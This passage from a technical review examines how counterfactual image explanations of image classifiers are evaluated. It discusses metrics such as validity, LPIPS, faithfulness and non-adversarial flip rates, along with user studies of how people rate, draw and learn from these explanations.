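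Viewers can also miss differences. Qiao and colleagues found their ImageNet images visually indistinguishable from ACE's. For pictures of horses and zebras, however, their method changed the label in 93.33% of cases and ACE in 76.67%, and the average LPIPS was 0.047 for their method and 0.167 for ACE. Viewers could not have seen the difference in validity, because measuring it requires running the classifier. But all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 images per pair of classes, so the gap in validity may amount to just five images.

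Often both the score and the viewer are right, because the score measures a different property from the one the viewer judges. The altered 7 that still looks like a 7 is closer to the original than the convincing 9 is. Pixel distance misleads only someone who treats it as a measure of overall quality. Similarly, Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that SCE often changed the label by adding masks and textures that no real face has. SCE still had a high non-adversarial flip rate, because that score measures whether two classifiers assign the new label, not whether the face looks real.

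Bender, Kunz and colleagues drop FID from their evaluation because it cannot score a single explanation. They also drop two closeness scores, LPIPS and pixel distance, because these favor many small changes over one clear change. They print every attempt by six explainers on sixteen randomly chosen faces to catch what their remaining scores miss, and count this figure as part of the evaluation. Dropping closeness scores seems too strict, since an explainer that changes the hair and also replaces the background gives a worse explanation than one that changes only the hair. Closeness scores are still useful for comparing images that reach the target class through the same visible change.

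If researchers are unsure whether a metric is at fault, they can test it on images whose quality nobody disputes. For a plausibility metric on MNIST, they could use real 9s, blank images, 9s with specks, and 7s with specks that make the classifier output 9. A metric that ranks the blank images above the real 9s is unsuitable. One that scores the 7s with specks as highly as the real 9s may still be useful for detecting blur or broken strokes, but it cannot show that an explainer has produced a 9.

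## Can a convincing counterfactual image misrepresent the classifier?

A counterfactual image can get the target label, look real and stay close to the original, and still show changes that were not needed for that label. Suppose a smile classifier responds only to visible teeth. People who show their teeth usually also raise their cheeks and narrow their eyes, so a generator trained on photographs may tie all three changes to a single number in its latent code. A search that adjusts this number to reveal the teeth will change the cheeks and eyes too. The face looks natural because these changes normally occur together, and a viewer will probably conclude that the classifier uses all of them.

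A helper classifier can mislead in a similar way, by steering the edit towards features that it has learned but the explained classifier has not.

Checking the label does not reveal either problem, because the label did change. Altmeyer and colleagues call this agreement *fidelity* and point out that every valid counterfactual has it by construction. Many images would get the target label, and the generator or helper can influence which of them the viewer sees.

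### Defining faithfulness separately

Altmeyer and colleagues define a faithful counterfactual in the same way as a plausible one, but replace the true distribution of the target class with the one that the classifier has learned:

$$x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y_t)$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights. An ordinary classifier does not come with such a distribution, so they derive one from its raw score for the target class. They call the negative of this score the *energy* E, which is low for images that the classifier scores highly. The sampling procedure described earlier, which starts from noise, then takes steps of the form

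$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla E_\theta(x_j\mid y_t)+\epsilon_j r_j$$

where ε_j sets the step size and r_j is random noise. (Their printed formula omits the gradient sign ∇, which the method needs.)

Their explainer, ECCCo, builds the same idea into its search. In simplified notation, it minimises

$$L\big(f(x'),y_t\big)+\lambda_1 d(x,x')+\lambda_2E_\theta(x'\mid y_t)+\lambda_3\Omega(x')$$

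The first two terms are Wachter's, and the third lowers the energy. The last, Ω, penalises uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, which lists every label still credible for an image at a chosen error rate. An image that could be a 7 or a 9 gets a larger penalty than one that could only be a 7.

The tabular California housing results also show how REVISE's separate generative model can hide a difference between classifiers. The "energy-trained" networks in the table had learned to model their inputs. Lower is better for both scores.

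| Explainer | Networks | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Ordinary | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| REVISE | Energy-trained | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | Ordinary | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| ECCCo | Energy-trained | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE gave equally plausible counterfactuals for both groups of networks, so someone who judged the networks by that plausibility would see no reason to prefer either group. ECCCo's counterfactuals were much less plausible for the ordinary networks, which is a useful warning about those networks. REVISE was also less faithful than ECCCo to the ordinary networks, though only by about 7%. For the energy-trained networks, the two explainers scored almost the same, as we would expect if those networks had learned what real data look like.

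The unfaithfulness score may work less well on images because it compares whole pictures. On FakeMNIST, a faithful edit changes only the ten-pixel strip, which hardly alters the average distance to the classifier's samples. An unnecessary change to the digit could alter that distance more. This may help explain why all five explainers scored between 0.243 and 0.250 on ordinary MNIST digits.

### What a robust helper adds

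Väth and colleagues measured the influence of a helper directly. They ran the diffusion explainer of Augustin and colleagues on 300 ImageNet photographs, aiming each at 11 target classes. They repeated this for seven classifiers, one of which was an untrained network with random weights, and for four versions of the explainer, with and without the robust helper and with and without the estimate of the clean image. This produced 92,400 images.

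Besides target accuracy, they report *oracle target accuracy* (OTA), the share of images that a different classifier, the oracle f_o, assigns to the target class:

$$OTA=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb 1\big[f_o(c(x))=y_t\big]$$

The original oracle score counts agreement on any class, but this one counts only the target class. The formula omits the explained classifier, so an image can count even if that classifier's label did not change.

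The table covers 300 images per classifier, each changed toward a similar class, such as from cheetah to leopard. The OTA ranges show the lowest and highest values across the oracles. The figures without the helper are calculated from the changes that Väth and colleagues report.

| Explained classifier | Target accuracy | OTA | Target accuracy, no helper | OTA, no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65–0.76 |
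| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 | 0.98 | 0.03–0.10 |
| UNet | 0.99 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.30 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.83 | 0.01–0.20 |
| Swin | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.71 | 0.01–0.28 |
| SimCLR | 0.45 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.57 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0.00 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 |

AlexNet, UNet, ConvNeXt and Swin gave the target label to at least 90% of their images when the helper was used. But in 12 of the 16 pairings of these classifiers with an oracle, the oracle gave the target label to fewer than half of the images. The robust network was the only classifier for which every oracle gave most of the images the target label. It was also the helper, so removing the helper made almost no difference to its results.

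Some of the disagreement comes from the oracles' mistakes. The robust network labels only 57.9% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, so it would probably misclassify some perfect images of leopards. But such mistakes cannot explain the whole gap, because ConvNeXt and Swin label about 87% of real photographs correctly and still assigned only 38% and 39% of AlexNet's counterfactual images to the target class.

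### The untrained-classifier test

The untrained network has learned nothing about leopards or any other class, so a recognisable leopard in its counterfactual images must come from somewhere else. The test works as follows:

1. Give AlexNet's architecture random weights and do not train it.
2. Run the complete explainer on it, including the robust helper.
3. Classify the resulting images with the untrained network. None of them received the target label.
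4. Classify the same images with the trained oracles. They assigned 14% to 23% of them to the target class.
5. Repeat the experiment without the helper. The oracles' figures fell to between 0% and 4%.

The helper therefore supplied nearly all of the recognisable change. The explainer is supposed to limit its influence by keeping each step within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient, but this limit is loose. In a space with as many dimensions as a photograph, the gradients of an untrained network and a trained helper are probably almost at right angles. If ĝ and r̂ are the two directions, each of length 1, the step closest to the helper's direction that the rule allows is about

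$$\cos 30^\circ\,\hat g+\sin 30^\circ\,\hat r\approx 0.87\,\hat g+0.50\,\hat r$$

Every step thus moves the image substantially in the helper's direction. An untrained network's gradient looks like noise, which the diffusion model tends to remove, so most of the change that remains visible may come from the helper.

The problem did not show up in the closeness and realism scores. The untrained network's images had an average LPIPS of 0.26 and an FID of 1.18, both better than the robust network's 0.38 and 1.87. But Väth and colleagues define FID as a comparison with the original photographs, so it favors small changes. They computed it from 64 features on groups of 50 images, which makes it a rough measure and explains why the values are so low compared with those in other papers.

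Väth and colleagues recommend rejecting every image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of the untrained network's images, but only about 1% of AlexNet's. Judged by a UNet oracle, 43% of AlexNet's images showed the target class when the explainer used the helper, but only 6% did without it. Most of the convincing images therefore depended on the helper, and the label check would reject almost none of them.

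The trained AlexNet still contributed to the result. With the same UNet oracle, the helper and an untrained AlexNet together produced the target class in 22% of images, about half the rate with the trained AlexNet. The trained network and the helper probably responded to some of the same features, but a reader cannot tell from one of these images which features they shared.

Without the explainer's estimate of the clean image, target accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.37 for ConvNeXt and from 0.90 to 0.35 for Swin. It did not change for the robust network or UNet, both trained on noisy images. Low target accuracy may therefore reflect a poor match between explainer and classifier rather than a classifier whose decisions are hard to change. Results were also worse when the target class was unrelated to the original image, such as guacamole for a photograph of a cheetah. AlexNet still assigned the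 target label to 96% of these counterfactuals, but the oracles identified the target class in only 18% to 22%.

### Two readings of a low oracle score

If the explained classifier labels an image a leopard and the oracles label it a cheetah, the explainer may have failed by producing an adversarial example. Väth and colleagues conclude on this basis that most of their classifiers yielded adversarial examples. But they also warn against blaming the explainer for the low scores. They argue that most of the classifiers rely on features that are not truly important to the class, and that an explanation revealing this should lower a user's trust in those classifiers.

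Delzer and Bender allow for the second reading by distinguishing "true" counterfactuals from "false" ones. A true counterfactual changes the feature that really separates the classes, such as the mouth in a smile task, while a false one changes something else, such as the watermark in their face photographs. An oracle that ignores watermarks would mark an image with only the watermark changed as a failure, even if the explanation is faithful.

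False counterfactuals can be more useful than true ones. In *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, the repair procedure behind the simulated user described earlier, a teacher sorts the counterfactuals into true and false. The procedure adds the false ones to the training data with their original labels, to teach the classifier to ignore the irrelevant change, and discards the true ones.

DiVE's non-trivial counterfactuals are false in this sense. Rodríguez and colleagues checked for them by showing 20 people valid counterfactuals of celebrity photographs and asking whether the attribute was present. The versions of DiVE that used Fisher information found more of these cases by the participants' judgement too. This is better evidence than an oracle's judgement alone, because a person can recognise a smile without having learned the data set's shortcuts.

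An oracle may have learned the same spurious correlations as the classifier, in which case a high oracle score is also misleading. For instance, another ImageNet classifier might also label a picture of flowers "bee".

Researchers can choose between the readings by training a second network with the same architecture and data as the explained classifier but a different random start. If the edit also changes the second network's label, it probably involves a pattern in the data. If not, the edit may depend on a quirk of the first network's weights. Neither result shows whether the explained classifier relies on the pattern in ordinary images. Testing that requires changing the feature by itself and measuring how often the label changes.

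### Benchmarks with known factors

It is difficult to change only one feature of a photograph. In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) object to comparisons on CelebA because its attributes do not fully describe the images and some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. An explainer could change the lighting or the background without affecting any labelled attribute. Velazquez and colleagues also argue that existing metrics do not accurately reflect how valuable an explanation is to users.

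Their alternative is a synthetic data set whose annotated attributes describe each image completely. The images are black-and-white characters that differ in attributes such as font, rotation and scale, and the benchmark can make some attributes correlate. A researcher can redraw a character with only its font changed and see whether the classifier's label changes. Suppose the label changes for 70 of 100 characters when the font is changed, but for only two when the rotation is changed. An explainer whose images mostly rotate the characters would then misrepresent the classifier, even if those images looked crisp.

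Kareem and colleagues agree that synthetic data could supply the ground truth that tests of faithfulness otherwise lack, but they point out that Velazquez and colleagues use a single synthetic data set and do not examine every pair of classes. A generator can also learn simple characters much more easily than faces, so a faithful result on characters may not carry over to faces. Velazquez and colleagues also have a stake in the comparison, since several of them developed DiVE, one of the explainers it includes.

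### Measuring which feature changed

Bender and colleagues also use data with known factors, as part of a broader set of tests. They take three requirements that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems, and adapt them to counterfactual images:

- *Fidelity*: the change is plausible, and the classifier responds strongly to it. This is close to faithfulness, and much more demanding than what Altmeyer and colleagues call fidelity.
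- *Understandability*: only a few features change, so a person can describe the edit.
- *Sufficiency*: the explainer shows enough different reasons for someone to act on them.

They measure fidelity in two ways. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of label-changing images that also change the label of a second network. They train this network to imitate the first, starting from different random weights:

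$$NA=\frac{N_{\text{both changed}}}{N_{\text{changed}}}$$

The *dominant rate* requires knowledge of the feature that the classifier mainly uses. It divides how often the counterfactuals change this feature by how often the feature actually dominates:

$$DR=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

If the background decides the label in 90% of cases and the counterfactuals change the background in 45%, the dominant rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if an explainer changes a feature more often than that feature decides the label.

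For understandability, they compare the largest change in any attribute with the average of the other changes:

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

Sparsity is about 0.92 if one of four attributes changes by 0.8 and the others by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and it is 0 if all four change equally. Sufficiency is the diversity between two counterfactuals of the same image. The *gain*, a separate test of usefulness, is the share of the classifier's errors that the repair procedure removes.

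The position and brightness of a square and the brightness of its background fully describe each image in the Square data set. The classifier is supposed to judge the square's brightness, but it learned to use the background's brightness, which correlated with the square's in training. All figures are percentages. FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME.

| Explainer | Label changed | Non-adversarial | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Gain |
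|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 87.9 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 93.4 |

DiME changed the label of almost a third of the images, but its dominant rate was zero, so its images did not show that the classifier relied on the background. The same thing happened on a subset of Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, in which all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. DiME changed the label in 93.0% of cases, so someone relying on the flip rate would have thought its explanations excellent, but its dominant rate was only 2.1%.

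ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate is also weak evidence, because it covers only the 3.4% of images that changed label. ACE had the highest sparsity in the table but zero gain, which shows that an explanation can be very concise and still be useless for understanding the classifier.

Despite these results, explainers still have reason to use generative models. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE, the share of images that changed label fell from 100% to 48.5%, and the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%. The diffusion model had been keeping the search away from changes that exploit quirks in the network's weights, though a generator can also add changes of its own.

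### Non-adversarial flip rates for DiDAE

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, compare the same explainers with DiDAE, which changes one feature at a time. DiDAE uses a foundation model, a large pretrained network that converts an image into a list of numbers z. It fits a simple linear score, wᵀz, to imitate the explained classifier. To reverse this score by changing only feature k, whose direction is v_k, it adds

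$$\delta=-\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

A diffusion model then generates the image that corresponds to z + δ. The linear score at z + δ is −wᵀz, so the imitation's decision always changes, although the classifier's may not.

The formula makes DiDAE change a feature more when the classifier uses it less. When wᵀz is 1, the edit moves by 2 if the score responds strongly to the feature (wᵀv_k = 1), but by 200 if the score barely responds (wᵀv_k = 0.01). A viewer who takes a dramatic edit as a sign of importance would therefore conclude the opposite of the truth. Bender and Morik note that some edits leave the range that the image-drawing part of the method can handle.

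Their main measure is the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR), which counts an attempt only if a second classifier also gives the target label. They call this second classifier a "ground-truth oracle", but it is again only an imitation of the explained one, so it cannot establish the true class. If the explained classifier relies on a watermark, a good imitation will probably give the target label even when the edit only darkens the watermark.

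NAFR can also fail to show a helper's influence. It would be 0 for the images from Väth and colleagues' untrained network, because that network never predicted the target label, even though the helper had drawn leopards that OTA revealed.

The table gives the results for two classifiers built on ResNet-18, an ordinary image network. The blond-hair classifier had learned to use gender as a shortcut.

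| Explainer | Square, NAFR | Square, gain | Blond hair, NAFR | Blond hair, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 | 8.8 | 12.0 | −5.6 |
| SCE | 36.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 17.5 | 75.7–82.6 | 42.0 | 20.4 |

Bender is the first author of the papers that introduced SCE and DiDAE, the two explainers with the highest rates. This does not make the results wrong, and the paper reports that the older SCE beats the newer DiDAE. The paper describes the lead as slight, though SCE's rate is about twice DiDAE's on both data sets. DiDAE's clearest advantage is speed. On Square, it produces about 64 images per second, while SCE takes almost a minute to produce one.

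The choice of oracle may favour SCE and DiDAE. SCE follows the gradients of a network trained to imitate the classifier, and DiDAE uses a linear imitation, so both search for changes that affect an imitation as well as the original. The oracle used to compute NAFR is another imitation. DiME and ACE follow the original classifier's gradients and don't use an imitation.

Gain is a more independent check because it depends on whether the images help repair the classifier. It strongly supports the ranking on Square, but on blond hair, SCE's gain is only about five percentage points higher than DiME's, even though its NAFR is more than four times as high.

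The rates also depend on the classifier. In the earlier study by Bender and colleagues, SCE changed the label of every Square image, and 96.1% of those changes passed the imitation test, which corresponds to an NAFR of 96.1%. Bender and Morik report an NAFR of 36.0% for the same explainer on a data set of the same name. The earlier classifier started from pretrained weights and the later one from random weights, which may account for much of the drop. Because an NAFR applies to one explainer paired with one classifier, a reader would have to rerun the test to know whether SCE's images can be trusted for a third classifier.

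## Do automated scores and appealing images agree with human understanding?

Researchers use many of the scores described so far to estimate what people want from an explanation. They can check these scores by asking people to rate counterfactuals, having people make their own, and testing what people know about a classifier after seeing its counterfactuals. These checks can give different results. Someone may like a 7 redrawn as a 9, even though they would have drawn it differently, and still be unable to guess how the classifier will label the next digit.

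### What people rate highly

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, the study mentioned earlier, Liedeker and colleagues compare seven automated scores with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. All the counterfactuals were tabular data rather than images. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method produced them by altering 30 descriptions of mushrooms that a classifier labels edible or poisonous, 30 records from a data set on obesity and 25 from one on heart disease.

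Two of the scores measure the size of the change, as the number of altered entries and as the L1 distance from the original. A third is the average distance to the five nearest training examples. An oracle score multiplies the target-class probabilities from two classifiers. A diversity score is high when the altered entries are unrelated to each other, and a completeness score measures how many of the classifier's most important features changed. The last one, the *trust score*, compares distances to two classes:

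$$\text{Trust}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

Here d_pred is the average distance from the counterfactual x′ to the three nearest training examples of its predicted class, and d_other is the same average for the closest other class. If d_pred is 2 and d_other is 3, the trust score is 1.5. Like IM1, the trust score measures how typical x′ is of its predicted class compared with another class.

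Participants judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers into one quality rating. The answers were mostly correlated, although the accuracy question is about the classifier, not the explanation.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with this rating (r = 0.307). A linear fit between the two accounts for about 9% of the variation (r²). The correlations for the other six scores were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

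It is unclear whether people preferred explanations with high or low trust scores. They answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), where lower ratings are better. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, the positive correlation means that higher trust scores went with worse ratings. The researchers don't mention a reversal, but they interpret the correlations as if higher ratings were better. Understandability has the lowest printed average, 1.87. The explanations were short tables with the changes highlighted, so people probably didn't consider understandability their weakest quality, which suggests that the averages were not reversed. The correlations could still come from reversed ratings, so only their size is safe to use.

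Pooling the three data sets can also hide relationships within them. On the mushroom data, four scores, including diversity and the number of altered entries, had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several of the ratings. On the obesity data, diversity, trust and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings. No correlation on the heart data was significant. Diversity therefore correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data, and these relationships may have cancelled out in the pooled result. A pooled correlation near 0 shows that a score has no consistent relationship with ratings, so it is unsuitable as a single score for every data set, but it may still be informative on a particular one.

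Papers often report several scores side by side, as if together they covered what people want. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. They measured success on counterfactuals that the models had not seen:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y_i is the average rating of counterfactual i, ŷ_i is the model's prediction of that rating, and ȳ is the average of all the ratings. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. A model that predicts the average rating every time gets about 0, and a model that does worse than that gets a negative number.

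Random forests, the best type of model, had an average R² of −0.474. They did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the example that the paper shows in detail. R² for that example averaged 0.067 over all 127 combinations of scores and reached 0.33 for the best combination. The 0.33 exaggerates how well the scores predict satisfaction because it is the best of 127 results.

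With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and could easily have missed weaker ones. Individual raters agreed little with each other, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable, which limits how closely any score can correlate with them. If half the variation in the average ratings were noise, a perfect measure of the underlying quality would correlate with them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The results are a good reason not to replace people's ratings of tables with these scores, but they don't show how well FID or LPIPS would predict ratings of images.

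Ratings of specific qualities predict satisfaction much better. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed 30 written scenarios based on tabular data. One tells a woman with a high-school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. After exclusions, 196 people rated each scenario for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities, such as fairness and completeness. A linear model predicting satisfaction from the seven ratings had an R² of 0.76, and about 0.72 on new scenarios.

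The two strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning that a person could make the change, and trust, meaning the belief that the change would have the promised effect. On a six-point scale, one extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. With both predictors removed, R² fell to 0.58.

The contrast with the automated scores is partly unfair because the same people rated both the qualities and their overall satisfaction, so someone who liked a scenario may have rated it highly on everything. But the importance of feasibility points to a gap in the measures for images, since feasibility is close to reachability, which none of the plausibility measures described earlier captures. Feasibility probably matters less for a redrawn digit than for a scenario about someone's own education or income. People can also trust an explanation wrongly,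 believing that a change would alter the label when it would not.

Some researchers use large language models to imitate human raters, which would be much cheaper. Domnich and colleagues consider these automated judges a useful addition but think they cannot yet fully capture what people express in their own feedback. Even a model that matched human satisfaction ratings perfectly would measure only what people like. Researchers would have to compare the judgements of a vision-language model (one that processes both images and text) with people's results on a test of understanding before using it to judge whether counterfactual images help people understand a classifier.

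### Which counterfactual images people make

Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to make counterfactual images themselves with a drawing tool. The researchers trained a network on MNIST and randomly selected 50 of the 107 test digits that it misclassified. The students saw each digit with its wrong and correct labels, such as a 5 that the network had labelled 3, and could add or erase pixels to help the program label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes.

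Delaney and colleagues also ran a pilot with five people and 30 misclassified sketches from QuickDraw, a collection of drawings made in 20 seconds. The network had learned five QuickDraw categories, including helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. For both data sets, they compared people's images with those from a version of Wachter's search, the prototype method, REVISE and CEM, which adds an autoencoder penalty to a similar search.

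On MNIST, people changed the digits significantly more than Wachter's search, CEM and the prototype method did, in both L1 and L2. REVISE made larger changes than people did in L1, but the difference in L2 was not reliable. Students instructed to make minimal changes edited less than the others, but still more than the three methods that make small changes.

For these comparisons, the researchers averaged all the human drawings of each digit into one image. Averaging can only reduce the measured change or leave it the same. If x is the original and x′₁ to x′ₙ are the drawings, then

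$$\left\|x-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}x'_k\right\|\le\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|x-x'_k\|$$

For example, suppose half the students turn twenty black pixels white in one place and the other half turn twenty white in another. Each drawing has an L2 distance of about 4.5 from the original. The average image has forty pixels at half brightness, so its distance is about 3.2. The students' individual edits were therefore at least as large as the study reports, which strengthens the conclusion that people do not make minimal changes.

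The evidence that people's images are also more typical of the correct class is mixed. The table gives the MNIST results.

| Source of image | Confidence | IM1 | Local density | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.72% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.17% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.25% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.76% |
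| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.05% |

"Confidence" is the average output for the correct class when the network runs repeatedly with some of its neurons switched off at random. "Local density" is high when an image lies in a region with many real images. For "substitutability", the researchers trained a simple classifier on the 50 counterfactual images and expressed its accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on 50 well-chosen real digits. Higher is better for every metric except IM1, where lower is better.

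People's images come first in three columns, but only their lead in confidence is large. Their substitutability corresponds to an accuracy of 37.8%, compared with 37.2% for the prototype method. The confidence measure also disadvantages explainers that stop searching soon after the label changes, because the network assigns their images low confidence. REVISE has by far the best local density. On QuickDraw, it also beat people on IM1, although it produced no image for many of the sketches.

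Delaney and colleagues also measured *prototypicality*, the similarity between a counterfactual image and typical real images of the correct class. They used the network's own training gradients for this. If ℓ is the training loss and θ contains the network's weights, the similarity of images a and b is

$$k(a,b)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(a)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(b)}{\|\nabla_\theta\ell(a)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta\ell(b)\|}$$

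This similarity measure is 1 if training on either image would move the weights in the same direction. By this measure, people's images were more similar to typical images than any explainer's were, on both data sets. Averaging may have contributed to this result, because it evens out individual quirks, but single drawings show the same tendency. When the network labelled a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the explainers that produced an image made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

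Delaney and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer explanations based on prototypes goes further than their evidence, since they asked people to draw images, not to choose between them. The students also had a practical reason to draw more than necessary. The tool, as described, let them draw, erase and start again, but not run the network on an unfinished edit, so they couldn't see when the label changed and it made sense to draw an unmistakable 5.

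The drawings are good evidence of what people consider a clear 5, and so of plausibility. They are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the students knew how people recognise digits but not how this network did. On FakeMNIST, people would probably redraw the digit and leave the coloured strip alone. The task was also unlike most uses of counterfactual images, since the students made a 5 look more like a 5, whereas an explainer usually has to turn a correctly labelled digit into a different one.

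### What people learn about the classifier

A test of understanding needs questions with known answers, so *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, each made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. In the pictures, blue was more common among Peekies and red among Stretchies when the leg position was ambiguous, and the shape of the blocks was linked to clear leg positions. The background colour and the animals' posture were unrelated to the class.

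The classifier was an invertible network φ, the kind that Hvilshøj and colleagues used. To produce counterfactual images, Sixt and colleagues moved an image's features φ(x) along the classifier's weights w and ran the network backwards:

$$x'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

Changing α produces a row of images in which an animal gradually becomes more like a Peeky or a Stretchy. The same network classifies and generates the images, so no separate generator can introduce additional changes.

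The comparison was a grid of 50 unaltered pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. The grid showed the classifier's behavior without explaining it. Other participants saw *concept* explanations, which highlight regions that match patterns inside the network. All participants watched tutorial videos and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance, recruited 240 people and kept 192 after checking their written answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50% by guessing.

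| Attribute | Relevant? | Counterfactual images | Plain grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| Background | No | 79.0 | 95.8 |
| Posture | No | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Overall | | 84.5 | 80.8 |

The overall difference was not significant, although with groups of 62 and 71 people, the study could have missed a small benefit. Concept explanations did far worse than either, at about 32%. Counterfactual images helped people notice the legs and the colour, but made them more likely to think the background mattered. The researchers had not planned the single-attribute tests in advance, but they corrected them for the number of comparisons.

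The mistakes about the background came from a change that many people did not see. A separate network measured each attribute along the rows of counterfactual images. The leg position changed by 0.662 on average and the background by only 0.045. Of the 62 people who saw these images, 29 wrote that the background did not change. Another 21 noticed that it did, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. These 12 account for nearly all the wrong answers about the background. Such a faint change would barely affect a closeness score, and most viewers would consider it almost harmless, but it misled about a fifth of the group.

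The 12 were not completely wrong. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the label changed in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for block shape and 41.7% for leg position. They still counted the background as irrelevant because changing it pushed the classifier towards Peeky about as often as towards Stretchy. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish an inconsistent effect like this from no effect.

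Earlier image studies give weaker evidence. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goyal and colleagues tested 26 people with explanations that marked the regions where two birds differed. Accuracy was 77.8% with these explanations and 71.1% with no explanation, but the group was too small to establish a difference. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people make QuickDraw sketches and showed them the classifier's labels. When the classifier got a sketch wrong, seeing similar sketches of the intended object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing sketches from other classes, which served as counterfactuals, did not.

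### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

Doctors need to know when to disbelieve a classifier, so an explanation should raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues tested this with their animated chest X-rays. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them false, for six conditions such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They saw each prediction once with three heat maps and once with the animation and its own heat map, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

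With the animation, average confidence rose by 0.15 for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 for false ones (p = 0.57). The radiologists therefore trusted correct predictions slightly more but did not become more suspicious of false ones. The animation helps them spot errors only if it raises confidence more for correct predictions than for false ones. The difference was 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09 if we treat the 480 pairs of ratings as independent, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

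The results varied by condition. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that for masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. It fell partly because the classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, and the animation showed the port shrinking, so a radiologist could see the mistake at once. This is how a counterfactual image should help, but masses showed the largest benefit of the six conditions, and each condition had only 20 correct and 20 false predictions.

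Both radiologists preferred the animations. One called them more intuitive, and the other wrote that they did much better than the heat maps. But their ratings showed little improvement in telling correct predictions from false ones, even though their opinions alone would have suggested a clear success.

Two other experiments, neither of which used images, also found that how much people like an explanation can differ from how well it helps them understand. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app for insulin advice, counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction and trust, but people did not become better at predicting the advice, and they followed the app when it was wrong. In Wang and Yin's experiment, counterfactuals improved people's predictions of a system's decisions but did not reliably increase their trust in it.

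### Closest or most plausible?

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, studied learning in an online game. Players choose which plants to feed a pack of aliens, and the pack grows after a good combination and shrinks after a bad one. Counterfactuals show how a different choice would have changed the outcome, and over several rounds players can work out which plants matter. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones kept near the training data to make them more plausible.

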